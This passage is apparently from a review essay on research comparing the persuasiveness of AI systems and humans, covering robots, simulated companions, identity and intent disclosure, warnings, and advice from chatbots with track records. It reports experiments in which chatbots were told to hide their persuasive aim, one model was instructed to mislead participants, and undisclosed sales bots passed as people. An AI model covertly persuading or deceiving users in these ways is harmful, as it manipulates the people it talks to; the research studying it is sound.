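These participants were answering a survey about a scam, not dealing with a caller who was waiting for their bank details, so the debt study is better evidence about what people do under pressure. The two studies don't establish whether today's AI voices are less persuasive than human ones, but neither shows the large lead that AI has in text.

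### Robots in the room

Much of the research on persuasive robots predates current language models, so the robots followed fixed scripts or relied on a hidden human operator. Researchers call the latter the Wizard-of-Oz method (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026, *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*).

The older findings don't suggest that a body alone gives a machine human authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews research on compliance with robots. In one experiment, participants given a tedious computer task protested more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another, people were less willing to comply with punishments that a robot administered.

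Several studies in the review found that making a robot look more human had no significant effect on compliance. Results on authority were mixed, and in one experiment people were more likely to comply with a robot that had no authority. The robot's manner seemed to matter more, for example whether its tone matched the seriousness of the task.

Language models let a robot hold an open conversation, but trials of such robots as persuaders are still very small. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot running GPT-4 Turbo, with 12 people. Participants divided money between fictional charities, lessons between school subjects and ingredients within a meal. After each decision, the robot argued for the option they had given the least, and they could then change their decision.

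Participants generally found the robot competent and friendly, and responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions accompanied by expressive gestures. They complained about delays and wanted arguments better suited to their own situation. The researchers say 12 people are too few for statistical conclusions. The trial had no human adviser and no version of the AI without a body, so it can't show what the body contributed.

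The same paper cites research in which robots held people's interest better than voice or text agents did. That could help a persuader who needs someone's attention for months, but a person can enjoy talking to a robot without taking its advice.

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to a robot whose words came from either a language model or a remote human operator, always in the same synthetic voice. Participants correctly judged which one was speaking in 71 of 136 interactions, about as often as they would have by guessing.

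Participants mistook the human operator for an AI in 50 of 68 interactions, but mistook the AI for a human in only 15 of 68. A person who speaks through a robot therefore seems to lose most of the benefit of being recognised as human. The experiment did not involve persuasion, and participants knew they were being tested on whether they could tell humans from AI, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

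Developers can put an AI persuader in the room by giving it a robot body, but nobody has shown that this gives it the influence a human gains by being there.

### Simulated company

Software can also supply a substitute for fellow followers. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI agent to a persuasive conversation, where it appeared to be another listener. They recruited 480 people in Japan and assigned 120 to each of four versions:

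- a conversation with the persuading agent alone
- a conversation with a second agent that came to agree, after a friendly chat with the participant
- a conversation with a second agent that came to agree, without the chat
- a conversation with a second agent that never agreed, after a friendly chat.

The persuading agent recommended regular or balanced meals. The second agent, Yuu, raised doubts at first. In the versions where Yuu came to agree, it did so in the third of five exchanges.

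Participants changed their attitudes more and found the conversation more persuasive when Yuu agreed than when Yuu remained unconvinced. The change was largest when they had first chatted with Yuu about everyday habits. Participants also became more accepting at the moment Yuu gave way.

The unconvinced agent resembles the companions who refused to continue in Milgram's experiments. Members of a real group can start to doubt at any time, but the designer of a simulated group decides whether to include any doubters.

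The effect may be smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment. Before the conversation, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which would have drawn their attention to Yuu's change of mind. Healthy eating is also easy to argue for, since few people object to it in principle.

Sasaki and Inaba review earlier experiments on whether people conform to robots, which had mixed results. In one, people did not conform when robots only stated their opinions, but in another they conformed to a group of robots. In a third, children conformed but adults tended to resist. Adding persuaders can also backfire, because people may feel excluded when several agents all press the same view. Yuu avoided this problem by starting on the participant's side.

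Simulated company can therefore replace some of the influence that other listeners have on a mild opinion, but it's a poor substitute for the group life of a closed movement. Yuu gave up nothing by agreeing, so it did not show belief through sacrifice. The lack of such sacrifice should matter most for claims that nobody can check, which Sasaki and Inaba did not test. They also did not ask participants to make sacrifices or meet the same companions again.

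### A known machine against a skilled human in person

No controlled experiment appears to have set a disclosed AI against a skilled human persuader in the same room. The nearest case is a public debate in February 2019 between Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and Project Debater, an IBM AI system. The audience of about 800 could see that one speaker was a man and the other a machine represented by a tall screen.

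Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that Project Debater lost the audience vote after arguing for preschool subsidies. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) reports that the machine and its human opponent apparently tied at changing minds, with 17% of each side switching. Both accounts could be right. If 80 people in 100 began in favour of subsidies, about 14 would have switched to opposing them, and only about three would have switched the other way.

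More than half of the audience said the machine had improved their knowledge of the subject, compared with about 20% for Natarajan. In the later text experiments, the persuader who supplied more information usually won. Here the machine seemed more informative but did not win, perhaps because Natarajan was there in person or because a 2019 system argued less well.

One staged debate can't separate these explanations. The audience heard both speakers, so we can't tell what either would have achieved alone. People at a technology company's event are also not typical listeners. In 2018, Project Debater had won one debate and almost tied another.

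A proper test would randomly assign listeners to a human in the room, the same human in a chat window, an AI speaking in the room, or the same AI in a chat window, and tell them whether it was a human or an AI. So far, researchers have compared humans and AI mainly in chat windows, usually without telling people which was which.

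## Experiments that tell people they face a machine

Some experiments test whether people resist persuasion more when they know it comes from a machine. Every participant reads the same message or talks to the same chatbot, and the researchers change only what they say about the source. They assign these descriptions at random, so an average difference beyond chance must come from the description rather than the arguments. Experiments that leave people to guess who is persuading them can't show whether knowing it is a machine makes them resist more.

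The measured effect of an AI label depends on what researchers compare it with. Comparing it with a human label shows how much a persuader gains when listeners take it for a person, which is the disanalogy of human credibility. To learn what identity disclosure would change in practice, researchers need to compare the AI label with no label. This second difference will be small if people can already tell that they are dealing with a machine, even if the first is large.

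### One message, different authors

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each received a message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI model wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model, told another that the author was a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

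The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Messages with the AI label moved it 1.04 points less than messages with the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80). Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference (0.11 points more, interval −1.73 to 1.96). About 95% of people shown the AI label and 89% of those shown the human label believed the label they saw.

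None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the label had no effect. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the average shift. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap between human and AI grew to 1.82 points, which was still not statistically significant. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. Labelling the persuader as AI may therefore make it modestly less persuasive.

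Two features of the design may have kept any penalty small. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views on, to leave the messages room to persuade. They also described both the AI and the human author as experts, and someone who distrusts "an AI" may distrust "an expert AI model" less.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used a conversation instead of a fixed message. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it with facts and evidence over two rounds. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style.

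Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots could weaken conspiracy beliefs, and one explanation was that people found a machine impartial. Boissin and colleagues concluded that confidence fell because of the facts, and that a human who could assemble the same facts would be as persuasive.

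The human label in this experiment was weak, because "expert" does not explicitly mean a person. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group wrote as if their partner had been human and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. A larger share of people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%). The result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and when they excluded people who suspected an AI. Still, the experiment could have missed some of the advantage of being human if many participants did not clearly think they were talking to a person.

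### An experiment in which the human label won

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test and got a different result. Their 554 participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds. One group knew it was an AI. The researchers told another group that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this more believable with delayed replies and occasional spelling mistakes. A control group talked with the AI about the fire service.

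Compared with the control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human label. The researchers had predicted the opposite. In the adjustment formula, this gives a value of s for being taken for a human:

s = (13.8 − 7.9) ÷ 13.8 = 0.43

Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically explained part of the gap. But they gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had been open to the arguments may have judged their partner more favorably as a result.

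The value of 0.43 may be too high. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted their partner was human. If such doubters are also harder to persuade, removing them made the human label look more effective. The researchers also had the AI write in a blunter, more human tone under both labels, which may have put off people who expected a polite machine.

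The researchers suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin and colleagues'. Health matters to people personally, so they may look harder at who is advising them. The public may also have become more wary of chatbots between the two experiments. Neither experiment varied the topic's personal importance or the date, so both explanations are guesses. Human credibility plausibly adds little when the subject is remote and considerably more when it is sensitive. Even in the less favourable result, more than half of the influence remained when people knew the persuader was a machine.

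### A label for people who already know

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared identity disclosure with intent disclosure. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, the week before an EU requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults each gave their opinion on one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then gave their opinion again.

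The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants had to complete at least two rounds and could complete up to six.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions. The chatbot had no information about which version it was in, so it could not adapt.

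| Version | Participants | What they saw | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 494 | A card before the chat and a permanent banner, both saying that this was an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 497 | The same card, plus the chatbot's goal, the position it would argue for and its instructions, with a banner saying it was instructed to change opinions | 6.3 points |

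The card with the identity label stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. Of those who saw only the identity disclosure, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but the label did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that a label makes no difference. It tests whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and a small or noisy experiment often fails to do so even when the label matters. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the label does matter. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

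Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this limit at 3.7 points. Their test has two parts, and the label counts as equivalent to no label only if it passes both:

- The data must rule out that the label reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more.
- The data must rule out that the label increased persuasion by 3.7 points or more.

Each part of the test allows a 5% risk of error. Both parts succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3.7 and 3.7 points. After adjustment for participants' first answers and the policy they discussed, persuasion was 0.06 points higher with the label than without it. The interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the limits.

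We can use the same interval to work out how much of the effect the label could have removed. The largest loss it allows is 1.97 points, out of a shift of 12.6 without a label:

1.97 ÷ 12.6 = 0.16

At this level of confidence, the label removed at most about 16% of the chatbot's effect, and the best estimate is that it removed none. The limit the researchers set in advance gives a looser ceiling of 29% (3.7 ÷ 12.6).

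The most likely reason is that the label told people what they already knew. Asked at the end of the survey whom they had talked to, 98–99% of participants in every version, including the one without a label, answered that it was an AI chatbot. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% said they had seen one.

The unlabelled result of 12.6 points therefore already measures persuasion by a known machine. If people discount what a machine tells them, that figure already includes the discount, and subtracting more for known machine identity would count it twice. The subtraction could still be justified for an estimate based on human leaders, because their followers knew the leaders were human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test a condition in which participants believed they were talking to a person, so their experiment doesn't show how large that subtraction should be.

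Participants answered the question about their partner's identity after the conversation, and some may have realised only partway through that they were talking to a machine. They were also members of an online research panel. People who seldom use chatbots might take longer to recognise one, and they could learn something new from a label.

### Sales calls in which disclosure came as news

Disclosure had a very different effect in *Machines vs. Humans*, which the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019. More than 6,200 customers received tightly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start of the call that it was a machine.

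Customers who knew they were talking to a machine had shorter calls and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than customers who didn't know, although both groups talked to the same system. They also became rude, according to Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020). Hang-ups don't fully explain the fall in purchases, which persisted when the researchers accounted for them.

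Several differences could explain why disclosure hurt sales so much here but had no measurable effect in the British experiment. An undisclosed machine voice on the phone could pass for a sales worker, so the disclosure gave customers new information. They had not asked for the call and nobody was paying them to listen. The researchers also measured purchases instead of opinions.

The calls also predate today's language models. In 2019 few customers would have had a useful conversation with a machine, so they had reason to expect little from one. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with earlier experience of AI, which suggests that the penalty may have shrunk since. It was also smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later in the call, after customers had heard what it could do. The 80% figure is best read as a historical result about scripted bots making unsolicited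 calls. It still shows that disclosure can matter a great deal when people would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

### Why intent matters more than identity

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, intent disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect. It reduced the 12.6-point shift seen without disclosure by 6.77 points (95% interval 4.36 to 9.19), or 54%. The ends of the interval correspond to reductions of 35% and 73%. The estimated shift was smaller with disclosure for all 60 policies.

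The researchers explain this through persuasion knowledge, the term Friestad and Wright introduced in 1994 for what people have learned about how others try to influence them and how to respond. A person who recognises an attempt at persuasion can look for missing facts and ask why the speaker chose the ones presented. For example, a shopper benefits from knowing that the sales assistant earns a commission on the most expensive model, but not from knowing that the assistant is human. An AI label likewise identifies the speaker as a machine without revealing the purpose of the message.

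The participants' other answers fit this account. The identity label did not make them more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, but intent disclosure raised this awareness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. People who saw the intent disclosure also said they had argued more with the chatbot in their heads, and they explicitly disagreed with it in 15.5% of conversations, compared with about 7% in each of the other versions. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

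The experiment doesn't establish that persuasion knowledge caused the reduction. The researchers measured awareness and counterarguing after the second opinion question. The disclosure also combined several pieces of information, including that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, which alone might make people suspicious. And people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded.

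### Warnings that name no particular goal

A general warning may help people resist AI persuasion even if it doesn't tell them what the AI will argue for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which position the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

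The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics and types of argument. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, while attitudes shifted by 8.42 points without a warning. This would suggest a reduction of about a quarter, so the size of the benefit depends on how the results are averaged. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is some evidence that it made them more alert to persuasion without putting them off AI as a whole.

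A chatbot also persuades less when people suspect it of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The stronger version of this message reduced the correction by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%), so it made accurate information less persuasive. As in the British experiment, people who read it wrote more and argued more.

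*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophantic AI, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. Simply disclosing that the system was an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the system and made them less willing to return to it, but had a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. Knowing how persuasion works may protect people less against flattery, because they have little reason to look for flaws in what they already want to believe.

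Human persuaders would probably also lose influence if they had to disclose their intentions. Psychologists were studying how forewarning makes people resist persuasion decades before persuasive chatbots existed. Preachers and agitators usually made no secret of wanting converts, so their record of success already reflects any resistance this caused. None of these experiments tested the same disclosure of intent with a human persuader, so they can't show whether a machine loses more influence. A chatbot might lose more if its users treat it as a reference tool and don't expect it to take sides.

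Intent disclosure also depends on somebody knowing the intent and reporting it honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the organisation behind a chatbot could mislead people, and argue for binding disclosures that outsiders can check. If a model pursued an aim that its developer did not know about, nobody could write an accurate disclosure, but a general warning like Orchinik and Rand's would still be possible.

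### Lower ratings without less influence

Many earlier studies asked people to rate labelled text instead of measuring whether it changed their minds, and they often found that people rated text lower when it was labelled as AI-written. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment by Karinshak and colleagues on messages in favour of vaccination. People rated AI-written messages above those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when the messages had no labels, but once labels were added, they preferred the agency's messages and trusted the AI-written information less.

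*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use also reduced trust in the person or organisation behind the work. This reduction was smaller among people with positive views of AI.

Ratings and attitude change can differ because they measure different things. Suppose a reader learns from an article that a medicine costs three times as much in her country as in the one next door. If a label says that an AI wrote the article, she may rate it as less trustworthy, but she has still learned about the price difference, and it may still change her view on importing medicines. People can also use a rating to express their general opinion of AI, which may have had little influence on how they read the text. Gallegos and colleagues cite research showing that ratings of political content do not necessarily match how persuasive it is.

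In the sycophancy experiment, the two measures diverged within one group of participants. The declines in trust were also small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Declines that small could be real and still have little effect on how people use advice.

A label can matter more when the origin of the material is itself evidence. A photograph supports a claim only if a camera recorded the event, whereas an argument about the minimum wage doesn't depend on its author in the same way. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, an "AI-Generated" label on social media posts with images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations. The label "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because it implies that somebody intended to mislead.

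Some of the apparent penalty for AI may come from people rating messages more highly when they think a human wrote them. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to judge the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments scored 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when participants thought an AI had written them, and 3.35 when they thought a human had. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. Participants also spent less time on the comments in the groups that credited a human, so they may have checked the reasoning less carefully. If this carries over to persuasion, passing as a person would help a machine most when its arguments are weak.

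Strong arguments may make the label matter less. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ji and Zhang found an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but that good arguments partly made up for it. Gallegos and colleagues' messages relied on evidence and had no factual errors, which may be why their label mattered so little.

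### Short conversations that people are paid to finish

A label could reduce an AI's total influence by discouraging people from talking to it. The persuasion experiments could hardly detect this, because participants had to read the message or complete the rounds to finish the survey. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, only five of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit there. Many more might leave outside a paid survey.

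For example, suppose a label leaves the shift at 12.6 points among people who hold the conversation, but half as many people start one. The average shift across everyone the campaign contacts would fall by half, even though the experiment would correctly show no effect on persuasion among those who talked. This matters most for unsolicited messages, and less for chatbots that people choose to use every day, because those users know they are talking to a machine.

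The conversations were also short and mostly factual. Facts can persuade regardless of who presents them, but a personal story depends on the speaker having lived through it. A chatbot that claims to have lost a child in a car accident is unlikely to move people who know it is a chatbot. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could reduce persuasion more if AI messages become more personal and imitate human appeals. Such appeals are closer to a preacher's methods than policy arguments are.

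These experiments also did not follow anyone through months of contact with the same system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to an intent disclosure and stop noticing it. But repeatedly finding errors might make a user distrust the chatbot more than any label would.

The human labels gave participants much less reason to trust the writer than followers of closed movements had to trust their leaders. Participants read that an expert or a student was writing to them, but they had no name, face or shared history to connect with the supposed human, and they didn't see that person risk anything for the message. A small difference between the effects of the "AI" and "policy expert" labels therefore can't show how a known machine would compare with a person whose sacrifices the listener has watched for years.

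## Experiments in which people yield more to a machine

In most labelling experiments, telling people that they faced an AI made little difference or made the AI less persuasive. In other experiments, people listened more willingly, or changed their minds more, when they thought they were dealing with a machine. If this were generally true, it would be a reason to raise estimates of an AI's influence when people know it is a machine.

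Researchers explain the finding in different ways. People may see little point in arguing with a machine, expect it to be better informed and less biased than a person, or lose less pride by giving in to it.

### Little point in arguing

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments that he and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote the partner's replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial position.

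Participants who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

Tomaino explains the result as a chain of four steps:

1. People think that an AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, many participants said that it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded.
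2. People enjoy arguing partly because they might change the other person's mind, so they see less point in arguing with an AI.
3. Because they argue less, they come up with fewer reasons for their own view.
4. Without those reasons to strengthen their view, they are easier to persuade.

The researchers tested this explanation by giving people a reason to argue. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When they replaced the conversation with a single message that participants could not answer, the AI lost its advantage over the supposed human.

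These tests are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would be, because the researchers directly changed people's reasons for arguing. However, a participant with the goal of winning may also become more attached to their side, whoever the partner is. Tomaino describes the direction of the effects but not their size, so the tests don't provide a value of s for the adjustment formula.

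People may also stop believing that an AI can't be persuaded. Many chatbots give way when a user pushes back, and someone who has often seen this might start arguing with them as they would with a person.

### A source that seems neutral

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine's output is accurate and objective without checking whether that particular machine is. Someone who relies on it credits an AI with expertise and fairness before reading its argument.

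Lu, Tormala and Duhachek tested something close to this in four experiments, which Walsh (2025) summarises for Stanford's business school in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Each participant read a message arguing against their own view on a policy. For example, people who favoured vaccines read a case against vaccination. Everyone in an experiment read the same message, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

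In the first two experiments, participants were more receptive to the opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them. In the third, they were more willing to share the arguments and look for more information about them. In the fourth, they felt less animosity towards the other side. Participants considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person, and Tormala says all three beliefs made them more willing to engage.

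An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, gives a related reason. Its studies, which had 1,668 participants across them, are based on the idea that people see artificial agents as having no goals or intentions. People therefore pay more attention to how the agent does its job than to why. Listeners who don't ask why a speaker wants something are less likely to suspect a motive.

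None of the four outcomes Walsh describes is a change of opinion. Willingness to hear the other side is a step towards changing one's mind, but a reader can find an argument reasonable, share it with a friend and keep the same view. Openness may matter more outside the laboratory, where a persuader first has to get people to listen.

People do not always see AI as neutral. Ballot and colleagues studied people with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines, who rated a supposed human as more neutral than a labelled AI. The machine heuristic may therefore depend on the subject and on what people have recently heard about the company behind a chatbot.

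### Giving in without losing face

People often dislike admitting to an opponent that they were wrong. A machine can't gloat or think less of them, so changing their minds in front of one may hurt their pride less.

The main evidence comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 820 Americans debated propositions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. The two sides spent about ten minutes making opening arguments, answering each other and concluding. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate, then guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

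About 75% of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. People who believed they had debated an AI were more likely to move towards their opponent's view. PsyPost suggests that an AI opponent may seem less personally threatening.

Salvi and colleagues assigned opponents at random, but participants formed their own guesses about whether they had debated an AI. Those guesses depended partly on how the debate had gone, and this alone could produce the pattern. The figures below are invented and assume that fluent opponents persuade 40% of people and clumsy ones 20%, that fluent opponents more often look like an AI, and that the guess itself has no effect on persuasion.

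| | Guessed AI | Persuaded | Guessed human | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 debates with a fluent opponent | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 50 debates with a clumsy opponent | 20 | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| All 100 debates | 60 | 20 (33%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

In this example, people who guessed "AI" were persuaded more often only because they had met more of the fluent opponents. Being persuaded could also influence the guess, since someone who has just lost an argument may prefer to think a machine won it.

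The debates are also a weak test of pride because Salvi and colleagues assigned the sides at random. Many participants argued for a position they didn't hold, and abandoning it would not have embarrassed them much.

Tomaino and Jung's results also fit the pride explanation less well than their own. Telling people that an AI can be persuaded gives them a reason to argue with it, but it is not obvious why this would make giving in more embarrassing. Researchers could test the pride explanation directly by telling some participants that their partner will see their final answer and others that the partner will not. If pride matters, people should give in to a human more readily when that person will not see their answer.

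### Advice from a chatbot with a track record

Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation, so participants can't learn whether the AI deserves their trust. Older forecasting research suggests this matters. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

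The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot from a machine at first and lose confidence when they see it fail. Both come from studies of simple advice, such as numerical estimates, whereas a chatbot can also explain its advice and answer objections.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advice given in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half of the time or always wrong.

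The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and told 123 students the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student. The share of students who adopted its answer depended on its record:

- 95% when it had always been right
- 80% when it had been right half of the time
- 61% when it had always been wrong.

The researchers had picked a final question that the student was unsure about, so some students would have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of switching anyway as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence was 0.21, which gives about 40%. Students switched clearly more often than that, even when the adviser had been wrong four times in a row.

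People discounted a consistently wrong model only when they were told the right answers. Across the experiments, people who got this feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. The researchers describe the two models as equally persuasive without feedback, so the ten-point gap doesn't mean that being wrong made a model more persuasive.

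Students in the first experiment also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the model had instructions to mislead them. A person who notices that a chatbot is unreliable may therefore miss that it is pursuing its own goal.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with other participants who acted as advisers. People relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65% of the time. The AI also gained more than the humans did from a perfect record. The only other record tested was being right half of the time, so the result also means that the AI lost more from being less accurate. This fits both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation.

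These questions had correct answers that could be revealed immediately. Jones and colleagues point out that events never decisively settle many political and personal questions, and the same is true of most claims that closed movements make. A persuader who sticks to such claims has no visible record of errors to overcome. But the conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average, and following advice on a physics puzzle is a much smaller step than giving up a job or a family.

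### Separating identity from message quality

The 18-point gap between 83% and 65% doesn't show how much people trust machines as such. The human advisers wrote their own messages, so the two kinds of adviser differed in what they wrote as well as in what they were. If the two effects simply add up, then:

observed gap = effect of the messages + effect of identity

The AI's messages could account for all 18 points, with identity making no difference, or they could have added 28 points while distrust of machines subtracted ten. If identity accounted for the whole gap, the value of s for being human would be negative, (65 − 83) ÷ 65 = −0.28, and the adjustment formula would raise the estimate by 28%. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. In the first of the four experiments, the instructions called the AI only "an advisor", so its strong influence there may have come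 more from fluent answers than from any belief about machines.

Other studies suggest that the messages matter a great deal. In one comparison, GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as a human persuader and offered practical help such as naming vegan brands, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). In the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length.

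The debates with GPT-4 also suggest that people did not yield mainly because their opponent was a machine. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that participants moved towards its view were 81.7% higher than in debates between two humans. Without that information, the odds were only 21.3% higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. If being a machine were the main reason people yielded, GPT-4 should have had a clear lead in both versions.

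AI messages aren't always more persuasive than human ones, either. Walsh also describes surveys by Robb Willer and colleagues in which people read policy messages without learning who wrote them. The AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of 200 people conducted in Hebrew, language models and humans changed participants' opinions by similar amounts, both in Telegram conversations and without live conversation.

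Researchers can separate the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who readers are told wrote it by varying both. Some participants would get messages written by an AI and others messages written by a human, and half of each group would read that the author was an AI. Tomaino and Jung, and Lu and colleagues, kept the messages the same and changed only the label, so their results are better evidence about identity than the larger gap that Jones and colleagues found.

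### Who is more susceptible

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) looked for large differences between people that an average can hide. They used Talk2AI, a study of 770 Italian adults. Each participant was paired with one of four language models and had four conversations with it, a week apart, on a single topic, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their views.

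Participants reported more change if they:

- trusted language models more
- were more agreeable or more extraverted
- had a higher need for cognition, which means that they enjoyed effortful thinking.

The researchers' model predicted about a third of the variation in reported change from participants' backgrounds, psychological traits and behaviour in the conversations. Most participants' convictions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, despite repeated conversations with the same chatbot.

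The link with trust is plausible, and Carrillo and colleagues measured trust before each conversation, so that trust was not simply a reaction to having just been persuaded. But people who trust chatbots may also be more inclined to credit one with changing their mind. The word "only" in the paper's title is too strong for a finding based on self-reports. The study also had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a person would have influenced the same people just as easily.

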